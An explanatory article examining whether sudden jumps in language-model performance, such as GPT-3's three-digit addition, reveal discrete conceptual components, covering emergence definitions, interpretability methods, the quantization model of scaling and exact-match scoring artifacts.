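# Whether sudden performance gains reveal the conceptual components a neural network has learned

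## Performance curves and the parts of a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An automatic procedure called training changes these numbers little by little until the network does well on a stock of examples, so the people who build a network can measure what it gets right without knowing how it does so. Its scores during training are one of the few clues they have. On some tasks the score stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Some researchers infer from such a rise that the network has just acquired a distinct part of a larger skill, which it can then reuse elsewhere.

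The best-known case is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model (a network that predicts text) that OpenAI built in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives results for a family of models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. For each kind of problem, the researchers drew 2,000 random examples, showed the model a few solved problems first, and counted only exactly correct answers. On three-digit addition, the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored below 10%, while the largest scored 80.2%. The same two models scored about 50% and 100% on two-digit addition, and the largest scored about 25% on four-digit addition. The researchers searched the training text for the three-digit addition problems and found 17 of the 2,000, too few for memorization to explain the score.

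They also noticed that wrong answers often lacked a carried 1. Carrying looks like a part that a network might have or lack. A network that added every column correctly but never carried would get about 17% of random three-digit sums right (the chance that no column exceeds 9 is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55), and learning to carry would raise its score to 100%. But the 13-billion-parameter model scored below 17% on three-digit sums, so it lacked more than the ability to carry. It scored about 50% on two-digit sums, only 30% of which need no carry, so it must have carried correctly some of the time.

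### Training, loss and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each training step compares these probabilities with the tokens that actually follow in a batch of text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. Training reduces an error called the loss. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%.

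Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test questions that the model answers correctly. Under exact-match scoring, an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. The loss, by contrast, averages over all kinds of text, so a change in a single ability barely affects it. If sums make up a thousandth of the total loss and the loss on them suddenly halves, the average falls by only 0.05%. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) grouped the loss curves of individual examples by when they changed, and found many abrupt improvements that the averaged curve concealed.

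During training, engineers periodically save copies of the network, called checkpoints, so that researchers can later test what it could do at step 20,000 or step 200,000. A number called the random seed determines both the starting values of the parameters and the order in which the network sees the text. Changing only the seed produces a different network, so researchers cannot tell from one seed's curve whether a pattern comes from the task or from chance in that run. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, an older model that fills in blanked-out words, with three seeds. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps each time.

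### Training steps, model size and product releases

The BERT and GPT-3 curves have similar shapes, but the horizontal axis is training time for BERT and network size for GPT-3. Chen and colleagues tested one network at successive checkpoints during training, then did the same for other seeds. The GPT-3 arithmetic scores come from separately trained networks that researchers tested after training, so no network in that plot went from below 10% to 80%. Saying that GPT-3 "suddenly learned" to add at some size is imprecise, because the plot compares a finished network that could add with a smaller one that mostly could not.

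A sudden gain during training may not appear when final performance is plotted against model size. Suppose networks of every size in a family suddenly improve at addition around step 25,000, and all of them train for 300,000 steps and reach equally high final scores. The plot against size is then flat. A jump can also appear only in the plot against size, if accuracy climbs gradually in every run but the level it reaches depends steeply on size.

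A jump during training sometimes produces a jump with model size. Suppose a small network's score jumps after 400,000 training steps and a large network's after 200,000. If both are trained for 300,000 steps, only the large network reaches its jump, so the final scores jump with size. Training both for 500,000 steps would have erased the difference. Some causes produce jumps only during training. For example, engineers often schedule reductions in the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, and the loss can fall sharply when the rate drops.

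"Size" can mean a model's parameter count or the computation used to train it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of steep curves from earlier work and plotted them mainly against training computation. The two measures usually rise together, but not always. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and took about as much computation to train. The spacing of the models also affects how sudden a gain appears. The GPT-3 family goes from 2.7 to 6.7 to 13 billion parameters and then straight to 175 billion, and a gradual rise across that thirteenfold gap looks the same as a sudden one.

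Released products are the hardest of the three to interpret, because their makers change the data, the training methods and often the design along with the size. In Wei and colleagues' plot of an arithmetic benchmark, accuracy rose above near zero at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google model. On 14 other tasks, Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and the splitting of numbers into digits as possible reasons for PaLM's advantage, but nobody had run the costly experiments needed to test them.

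Three open models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 98.5% and 100% on the simple addition problems in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025). These problems differ from the 2,000 sums used in 2020, so the comparison is rough. Still, 13 billion parameters was clearly a threshold for one family of models, not for addition in general.

### Two definitions of a sudden gain

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a plot, the score stays near the level of random guessing until the models reach some scale, then rises well above it. Random guessing scores 25% on a question with four options and practically zero on a three-digit sum.

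The one-sentence version puts no condition on steepness. An ability that grew in even steps from zero would satisfy it, and only the description of the plot rules that out. The verdict also depends on which models happen to exist. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at their largest sizes in the tests that Wei and colleagues plot; the ability joined the list once PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, beat chance. And the threshold marks the point where a score leaves the floor, which can be well before the score is any good. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 still got fewer than one in ten right. (Researchers also dispute, as Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* recounts, how far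 all-or-nothing scoring creates such jumps in the first place.)

Chen and colleagues use a definition that fits any curve with evenly spaced points. Let *f(t)* be the score at time *t* and *d* a fixed distance along the axis. The break is the *t* that maximises

[*f(t + d)* − *f(t)*] − [*f(t)* − *f(t − d)*].

This is the gain just after *t* minus the gain just before it, in other words the acceleration. Where no checkpoint exists at the required distance, they estimate the missing value from the checkpoints they have. Here is the calculation for an invented run with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and *d* = 1,000:

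| Step | Score (%) | Gain before | Gain after | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2 | – | 1 | – |
| 2,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 1 | 26 | **25** |
| 5,000 | 30 | 26 | 41 | 15 |
| 6,000 | 71 | 41 | 9 | −32 |
| 7,000 | 80 | 9 | 2 | −7 |
| 8,000 | 82 | 2 | – | – |

The formula puts the break at step 4,000, where the score is still 4% and is just starting to rise. The score climbs fastest later, between steps 5,000 and 6,000. Anyone who compares a network "before and after the jump" therefore has to specify which moment they mean.

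The location of the break also depends on which checkpoints were saved. If the engineers had saved only those at 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 steps, *d* would be 2,000, the accelerations would be 26 at step 3,000 and 23 at step 5,000, and the break would move to step 3,000. Every curve has a break by this definition, even a nearly straight one. The series 10, 20, 31, 41, 50 has its break at the second point, with an acceleration of 1. The size of the maximum acceleration therefore matters as much as its location. For a quantity that falls, such as the loss, one flips the sign first, because otherwise the formula gives the point where the fall levels off.

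### What a component looks like in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that works through text in layers. For every token position the network keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. A second unit, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, write this, with some scaling left out, as

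*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ,

where *h*ₗ is the stream after layer *l*. Because each part adds its output to a running sum, a researcher can strike out one term and leave the others of that layer in place, although later layers will react to the changed sum.

The most tangible candidate for a component is a single attention head, such as one that always attends to the previous word. A component can also be a direction in the network's activity, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers look for these combinations because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. If the activity at some position is (2, −1, 3) and the direction for "a carry is due" is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the carry signal there has strength 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. Real networks have thousands of numbers at each position, but the calculation is the same.

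A circuit is larger still. It is a set of heads, MLPs or directions, together with the connections through which one uses another's output. The standard example is a pair of heads that continues a repeated sequence by copying from earlier text. Any of these counts as a component only if it does one job and a researcher can remove or alter it separately.

### What probes, ablation and patching can show

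A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activity. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes on 70% of a set of 800 three-digit additions and tested them on the rest. The probes had to predict the first digit of the answer that the model was about to give. A linear probe, which can use only weighted sums of the network's activity, did poorly at every layer. The model still produced that digit, so its activity must have determined the digit in some form. The failure shows only that a linear probe could not read it.

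Even a successful probe can mislead, because the activity also contains the two numbers in the question, and a powerful enough probe could learn to add them itself. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and, as a control, training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe that passes establishes that the information is present, but not that any later layer uses it.

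Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part. The researcher sets the part's output to zero, or to its average, and measures which abilities get worse. If the network then fails at sums with a carry but still solves sums without one, it needed that part for carrying. If no ability gets worse, that is weaker evidence that the part is unused, since another part may do the same job. Chen and colleagues caution that a part can look essential only because it is so entangled with the rest that removing it disrupts other computations. They also caution that ablating a trained network cannot show whether the network needed the part to *learn* the ability, because testing that requires intervening during training.

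Patching replaces activity instead of deleting it. For example, 27 + 35 = 62 needs a carry, and 22 + 35 = 57 does not. The researcher records the activity of a suspected carry head on the first sum and copies that activity into the network while it works on the second. If the answer changes from 57 to 67, with only the tens digit increasing by one, the copied activity caused a carry. The effect is usually partial, and researchers express it as a fraction. If the model gives the tens digit 6 a probability of 90% on the first sum, 2% on the second, and 68% on the second after patching, the patch has recovered (68 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 75%, of the difference.

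The same method can test whether a whole circuit is enough to produce a behaviour. Researchers keep the circuit as it is, replace everything outside it with activity from a different input, and check whether the behaviour persists. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, so even a good one tends to leave some of it unexplained.

The copied activity can also come from another checkpoint of the same training run, which would let one test what changed across a jump. A failed patch between checkpoints is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that an algorithm can persist through training while the heads that implement it change, so the head that does the carrying at step 50,000 may have done something else at step 30,000, when a different head did the carrying.

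## The argument from sudden gains to conceptual components

A missing ability to carry does not fully explain GPT-3's arithmetic scores, but researchers reason in the same way about many other tasks. The full inference, from a steep curve to a claim about what a network has learned, rests on five premises:

1. The jump is real. It would appear again with another random seed, more test questions or more closely spaced checkpoints.
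2. It reflects a change in the ability that the test targets, and not in something else that affects the score.
3. The change is the arrival of one discrete component, at the time of the jump.
4. The component is conceptual, and the network also uses it in other tasks.
5. The larger problem consists of such components, so jumps show which of them a network has and which it lacks.

Each premise can fail even if those before it hold. Suppose a network's score on three-digit sums rises from 4% to 80% within a thousand training steps, with every seed. The network may have been able to add all along and only now stopped spelling out its answers in words. If its addition did improve, several parts may have improved together. If a single carrying component appeared, the network may use it only for three-digit sums and handle subtraction by other means. Even a carrying component used in all arithmetic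 would not show that arithmetic is a collection of such components, because much of the network's skill with numbers may come from parts that developed slowly and never caused a jump.

### How strong a conclusion?

The modest conclusion is that some jumps in performance occur when a network learns a conceptual component. One well-studied case is enough to establish this, even if many other jumps have other causes.

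A more useful conclusion would be that a researcher who sees a new jump can reliably infer a component without opening up the network. That depends on how often jumps have other causes. Suppose a researcher tests 100 abilities and networks learn 30 of them by acquiring a single component. If 80% of those 30 produce a jump, and 20% of the other 70 produce one for some other reason, there are 38 jumps, of which 24 (63%) mark a component. If networks learn only 10 of the 100 abilities that way, the same rates give 26 jumps, of which 8 (31%) mark a component. The reliability of the inference therefore depends on how common discrete components are, which a researcher cannot tell from the curves alone.

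The most ambitious conclusion is that researchers can use jumps to count the components a network still lacks. If algebra needed ten components and a network had shown seven jumps, three components would remain. This requires a complete list of components and exactly one jump for each. But if a network learns two components in the same thousand steps, they produce one jump, and one component that is used in three tasks can produce three. Flat scores don't show how many components are missing either, because if a task needs five components and gives no credit for a partial solution, the score stays at its minimum whether the network lacks one or all five.

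### Discrete, conceptual and reusable

These three words describe separate properties, and a component can have any one of them without the others.

The argument from sudden gains concerns how a network acquires components. A component is *discrete* in this sense if the network either has a working version of it or lacks it, and spends little of its training in between. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) distinguishes this from discreteness in use, which means that each input either requires the component or does not. Carrying is discrete in use, since a column of digits either produces a carry or doesn't. A component that detects how formal a text sounds would probably be active to varying degrees, even if the network acquired it suddenly.

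A component is *conceptual* if it tracks one property, or carries out one operation, wherever the problem calls for it, including in cases absent from the training data. For example, a component that carries digits in addition should work on 478 + 256 even if the network was never trained on that sum.

In this argument, a component is *reusable* if the network actually uses it in more than one task, not just if a programmer could have used it that way. Removing it should harm performance on every task it is thought to support.

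A network could score perfectly on three-digit addition by storing a lookup table of answers for all 810,000 ordered pairs of the 900 three-digit numbers. Its score could even jump, because the entries might build up for a long time without effect until some part that retrieves them begins to work. That part could be discrete, and it could also be reusable if the network retrieved capital cities with it. But it would have nothing to do with addition, and the network would fail as soon as it had to add four-digit numbers.

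A general method of addition can also use memorized sums. A person who adds column by column recalls that 7 + 8 = 15, and the hundred one-digit sums work for numbers of any length. A large table of answers is disqualified because it replaces such a method, not because it is memorized. To tell the method from the table, a researcher has to test sums that the table could not contain.

A harder case is a set of many small rules that do addition jointly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something close to this in four language models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B. They used patching to find the circuit of attention heads and MLPs that matter for problems with two numbers. In the smaller Llama, this circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Within its middle and later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce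 the right answers. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. On 226 − 68, it therefore raised the probability of 158, but also of 151 and 179. Other neurons raised the probability of 158 under different rules, and their combined effect made it the most likely answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule type.

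Nikankin and colleagues also found that the rules appeared gradually over training, but such a collection could still produce a jump. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 12.5 points, and each new rule adds one point to the right one. The first twelve rules leave the network's answer unchanged, and the thirteenth corrects it. If many sums are corrected at about the same time, the network's score rises steeply. The thirteenth rule has no more to do with addition than the first twelve, so it would be misleading to describe it as the component that arrived at the jump.

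People can at least state a property like "the answer lies between 150 and 180", but some components may have no human name. Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer to write numbers in English, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". From its checkpoints they built a simplified model with 39 small output units, whose most likely token matched the original's 84.7% of the time. They then tried to describe when each unit was active, using one or two simple properties such as the preceding word or the position in the output. They graded each description with an F1 score, which is 1 if the description picks out exactly the cases in which the unit is active. On fresh data, the descriptions of 23 of the 39 units scored above 0.7.

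The other 16 might track properties that the researchers did not think to include, or no simple property at all. Under the definition above, a component can be conceptual without having a human name, but without a description of it, nobody can say which new cases it should cover or check that it covers them. Ablation can show that an unnamed component is reusable, and checkpoints can show that it formed suddenly, but neither tests whether it is conceptual.

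### "A naturally discrete category"

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra argue at the end of *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that a breakthrough in training suggests "a naturally discrete category", which the model either knows or doesn't, "with little middle ground".

This argument infers the nature of what a network learned from the pace of learning, which can be misleading. A network might learn to tell descriptions of warm days from descriptions of cold ones within a few hundred steps, even though "warm" has no sharp boundary. Canberra's status as the capital of Australia is about as discrete as a fact can be, yet the probability a network gives to "Canberra" could climb from 1% to 90% over thousands of encounters.

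The claim of "little middle ground" is also weaker than it sounds. A score that rises from 4% to 80% passes through the values in between, and a checkpoint saved at 40% would solve some sums and fail on others. A steep curve shows that this stage was short, but the network could still have changed in several steps during it.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra explicitly assume that examples share a skill if their losses change at similar times and along the same direction in the network's parameter space. Because they formed their groups on this basis, the groups can't independently prove that shared timing means a shared skill. One group in their arithmetic test did consist largely of digits that required a carry, which is the kind of check the assumption needs. They also remark that people think in categories and so find breakthroughs easier to interpret than gradual change, but this is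 a reason to hope that networks learn this way, not evidence that they do.

### The quantization model

The strongest theoretical support for the argument comes from work on why language models' average loss falls smoothly as they grow, while some individual abilities seem to appear abruptly. The loss follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the reducible part of the loss by about the same factor. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that this smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps.

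"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" names its hypothesis after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete packets. It defines a quantum as an "indivisible computational module" that retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. The hypothesis has three parts. First, prediction problems break down into quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Second, some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. Third, the frequencies with which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law.

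The derivation takes only a few steps. Number the quanta from the most to the least frequently used, and suppose that each token relies on exactly one of them. The share of tokens that rely on the *k*-th quantum is

*p*(*k*) = *k*^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If α is 0.5, that constant is about 2.61. The first quantum then serves 38% of tokens, the tenth 1.2% and the hundredth 0.04%.

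Let the loss on a token be *b* before the network learns the relevant quantum and *a* afterwards. Once the network has learned the first *n* quanta, only the tokens that rely on later ones still have the higher loss, so the average is

*L*(*n*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × [*p*(*n*+1) + *p*(*n*+2) + …].

The area under the curve *k*^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity is a good approximation to the sum of those terms, and it equals *n*^−α / α. This gives

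*L*(*n*) − *a* ≈ (*b* − *a*) / (α ζ(α+1)) × *n*^−α.

The left side is the excess loss, the part that further learning could remove. It is proportional to *n*^−α. With α = 0.5, going from 10 to 100 quanta multiplies it by 10^−0.5, which reduces it to about 32% of its previous value. Adding up the shares gives the same answer. The first 10 quanta serve 76% of tokens and leave 24% unserved. The first 100 leave 7.6% unserved, which is about 32% of 24%.

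The curve looks smooth because each jump is such a small part of it. When the network learns the hundredth quantum, the loss falls from *b* to *a* on only 0.04% of tokens.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters holds ten times the quanta. The excess loss therefore falls in proportion to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of parameters. They also assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples of a quantum to learn it. More data lets the network learn rarer quanta, but the number it learns grows more slowly than the data because each quantum is rarer than the last. The excess loss falls in proportion to *D*^(−α/(α+1)), where *D* is the number of training examples. With α = 0.5, ten times the parameters cuts the excess loss to 32% of its original value, while ten times the data cuts it only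 to 46%.

Several of these assumptions are simplifications. Letting the initial loss be higher for rarer quanta, for instance, adds a small logarithmic correction and leaves the curve close to a power law. The argument depends much more on the assumption that everything a network learns comes in discrete units, which the paper describes as probably its riskiest.

### A task made of quanta

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on a task they built to have the right structure. The input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits. Exactly one of them is on, and it determines which of 500 subtasks the network must solve. Each subtask is to compute the parity of three particular bits among the remaining 100, that is, whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. The network has to discover which three bits matter, and partial knowledge doesn't help, because someone who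 knows only two of the three bits can still only guess the answer. The researchers made the frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4, so some subtasks were far more common than others.

They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask the loss stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for common subtasks than for rare ones, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly along a power law. Larger networks learned more of the subtasks, as did networks trained on more data.

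Some measurements differed from the theory's predictions. The theory assumes that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, so a subtask half as common should take twice as long to learn. The measured time grew only as frequency to the power −0.81, so the network learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. The exponent for training steps was about 0.45, while the theory predicts 0.29. Results for network size were noisier than those for data, and the authors suspect that the random starting weights affect which subtasks a network learns.

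The theory's success is a little surprising, because it treats the quanta as independent even though all the subtasks in a network compete for the same parameters. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) offers an explanation. Parameters that help with common skills change much faster than those that help with rare ones, so the network learns in stages, with little interaction between skills. But the researchers put the quanta into the experiment's data, so the results show that discrete skills can add up to a smooth curve, not whether ordinary text contains such skills.

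### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of seven sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 10 million tokens of text. Losses near zero were the most common, but the rest spread over a wide range. The tokens therefore did not fall into two groups, solved and unsolved, as they would if every token relied on one quantum.

The curves for single tokens varied as well. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The paper calls the first kind *monogenic* and the second *polygenic*, terms borrowed from genetics, where some traits depend on one gene and others on many. Predicting a monogenic token depends on a single quantum, while predicting a polygenic token draws on several, each of which lowers the loss a little when the model learns it.

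This distinction makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline counts as many, so no curve contradicts it. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" acknowledges that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most tokens depend on many hidden discrete units. The paper used only one training run for each model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

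They also searched for quanta directly. For a given token, the gradient is the list of parameter changes that would most quickly reduce the loss on it. If a network predicts two tokens with the same internal part, their gradients should involve many of the same parameters. The researchers computed gradients for 10,000 tokens in the smallest Pythia model, measured the angle between every pair, and grouped tokens separated by small angles into 400 clusters. They used only tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and left out those it could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text, partly because early trials had trouble clustering them. The search therefore excluded the standard example of a circuit.

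Many of the clusters made sense, though not all. Most contained repeated predictions of the same token, usually for the same reason. One more abstract cluster grouped different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence.

The cluster sizes allow a numerical test. Pythia's loss falls with model size with an exponent of 0.083, so when the clusters are ranked from largest to smallest, their sizes should fall with a slope of −1.083 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and so count this as compatible, but the test is weaker than it appears. The theory depends on α, the amount by which the slope is steeper than −1, and the measured α of 0.24 is almost three times the expected 0.083. With α = 0.083, a model ten times larger has 83% of the smaller model's excess loss. With α = 0.24, it has 58%. On the parity task, where the researchers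 knew the true slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

The clustering also used a single finished model, so it can suggest that the network handles certain tokens in the same way, but it gives no evidence of whether the network learned that shared mechanism suddenly.

### From quanta to jumps, and back

If the quantization model is right, performance on a task that depends on one quantum will jump when the network learns that quantum. The argument from sudden gains relies on the converse, that a jump shows the network has learned one quantum, and this does not follow even if the model is right.

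If each quantum takes up a million parameters, models with 10 million, 100 million and a billion parameters hold the first 10, 100 and 1,000 quanta. For a task that needs quanta 40, 55 and 70, the smallest model has none of them and the middle one has all three, so the score jumps. A task that needs quanta 5, 50 and 500 gains one at each size, so its score climbs steadily. Both tasks need three discrete components, and whether the plot shows a jump depends on how far apart those components are in the ranking. Michaud and colleagues likewise write that a breakthrough on a task can mean either that the task depends on one quantum or that its quanta are close together in the sequence.

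Neighbouring quanta are also hard to separate in time. With α = 0.5, the first quantum is 2.8 times as common as the second, but the hundredth is only 1.5% more common than the hundred-and-first. If learning time depends on frequency alone, the network learns those last two at almost the same time, and performance on a task that uses both appears to jump only once. Minniti and colleagues likewise warn that a jump on a task cannot show whether the network has learned one reusable computation or several partial or joint ones.

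The smooth curve is also weak evidence of quanta, because other theories predict it too. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers to predict random walks among about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links. At each step, the walker followed one of the available links at random. The links themselves were also random, so the data contained no power law in which some steps were vastly more common than others. The loss still followed a power law in both model size and amount of data. A power law fitted the results with about 7 times less error than an exponential curve for model size, and 24 times less for data.

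Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the task amounts to learning a table of probabilities, and that counting how often each step occurs gives an excess loss roughly proportional to 1/*D*. Each entry becomes a little more accurate with more data, so a power law can arise without any entry being learned at a particular moment. The measured exponents do not fit the quantization model's formula either. With an exponent of 1.03 for model size, the formula gives 1.03/2.03, or 0.51, for data, but the experiments gave 0.75.

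A rival theory makes sharper predictions for real text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast the loss falls with more data from two measurements of a body of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context grows. The calculation closely matches the results of networks trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, without fitting any parameters. Neither measurement involves a list of discrete skills. Networks might still learn such skills, but the scaling curve isn't evidence that they do.

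### The hypothesis since 2023

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, call the assumption that subtasks are independent one of the main limitations of the earlier model. They changed the parity task to include four basic subtasks, in which networks computed the parity of 4 bits each, and a composite task, in which they computed the parity of all 16. When the training data included the basic subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, usually within 200 million examples. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 had learned it after 2 billion examples.

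A jump on the composite task, even one that follows jumps on all its prerequisites, does not prove that the network learned the task by combining them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the composite task much faster than networks with one, as we would expect if one layer worked out the four basic parities and the next reused the results. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned it, although they have no second hidden layer in which to combine the parities. According to the paper, the basic subtasks must therefore help in some way other than composition.

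The same work raises a problem with the word "module". The researchers trained networks on two separate families of subtasks and then removed all but the neurons most important to one family. In many networks, a little extra training partly restored performance on the other family, so the two families had shared neurons. The extent of this overlap varied a great deal with the random seed. A network can thus gain a skill in a clear jump without storing it in a part that can be cut out cleanly. The 2023 definition of a quantum does not distinguish between learning a skill suddenly and storing it in a separable part of the network.

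*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on Michaud's 2026 restatement of the argument. It keeps the assumption that a model either learns a quantum or does not, and adds that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills. It uses these ideas to motivate a formula in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is to train on. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the 2023 model to explain why a more expressive network design should also improve faster with scale. Both papers assume discreteness without testing it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after the fact, and that these quanta often match no interpretable skill.

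Minniti and colleagues give the most developed version so far. They order quanta by difficulty as well as frequency. The time a network needs to acquire a quantum is proportional to κ/*p*, where *p* is the share of examples that require it and κ measures how hard it is to learn given what the network already has. Computing *x*⁸ directly may be hard to learn, for example, but it becomes easier once the network can square a number. A network can therefore learn a computation that 10% of examples require after one that only 2% require, if the more common one is more than five times as hard. Learning the rarer one first may make the common one easier. The paper also defines a quantum as something the network acquires in one coordinated change. Every quantum then arrives suddenly by definition, and the open question is how much of a network's ability consists of quanta. Minniti and colleagues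 say it remains unclear how far this account extends to complex skills, which may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

One of their experiments bears on whether jumps can be used to list a network's components. They built a parity task with parent and child problems, where the answer to each child depends on the answer to its parent. When the children were only 1.1 times as common as the parents in training, the networks learned the parents first, as one would expect if they used the parents to solve the children. When the children were five times as common, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct shortcut. The correct answers were the same in both cases. A jump on a child problem therefore did not show that the network had already learned its parent.

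## Jumps produced by scoring and by chance between training runs

The argument's first premise is that the jump is real. That premise may be false if the scoring rule made steady progress look sudden. It may also be false if researchers trained only one network of each size, and one happened to learn the task while the next smaller one happened not to.

### How exact match turns steady progress into a jump

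Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If a network gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. A per-token accuracy of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.1%, 0.8 gives 11%, 0.9 gives 35% and 0.99 gives 90%. Improving per-token accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore raises the score by 55 points, compared with 11 points for the larger improvement from 0.5 to 0.8.

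Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, connect this calculation to model size. They suppose that the loss per token falls along a power law, (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, the chance of getting *L* tokens right in a row is

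exp(−*L* × (*N*/*c*)^α).

Here are the results for an invented family of models whose loss per token halves with each tenfold increase in size:

| Parameters | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy | Wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 0.69 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.35 | 71% | 2.9 | 3% |
| 1 billion | 0.17 | 84% | 1.6 | 18% |
| 10 billion | 0.09 | 92% | 0.8 | 42% |
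| 100 billion | 0.04 | 96% | 0.4 | 65% |

The number of wrong tokens falls fastest at the start, when the exact-match score hardly moves. Part of the flat stretch before a jump can also come from having too few test questions. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will most likely get none right on a test of 100 questions, but about ten right on a test of 10,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent, and they offer the formula as an approximation. The formula also doesn't explain all of GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition, from below 10% to 80.2%. It gives a total loss on the answer of 2.30 for a score of 10% and 0.22 for a score of 80.2%, so the loss on these sums must have fallen at least tenfold while the model grew thirteenfold. With the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues used for Pythia's loss on ordinary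 text, the same growth would cut the loss by only about 19%. Exact match made the rise look steeper, but the models' addition also improved much faster than their predictions of text in general.

### Changing the score

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. The researchers scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the correct answer.

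Exact match scores jumped with model size on the longer answers, while edit distance improved steadily. When the researchers generated more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. Each added digit also worsened both scores as the formula predicts, reducing exact match by a roughly constant factor and increasing edit distance by a roughly constant amount.

The steady improvement was measured at only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two, so a sudden change inside that gap could look gradual. Edit distance is also an imperfect measure of addition. For 100 + 278, the answers 376 and 978 each contain one wrong digit, but 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600. A model can get partial credit by learning how long answers usually are and which digit tends to come first, without being able to add.

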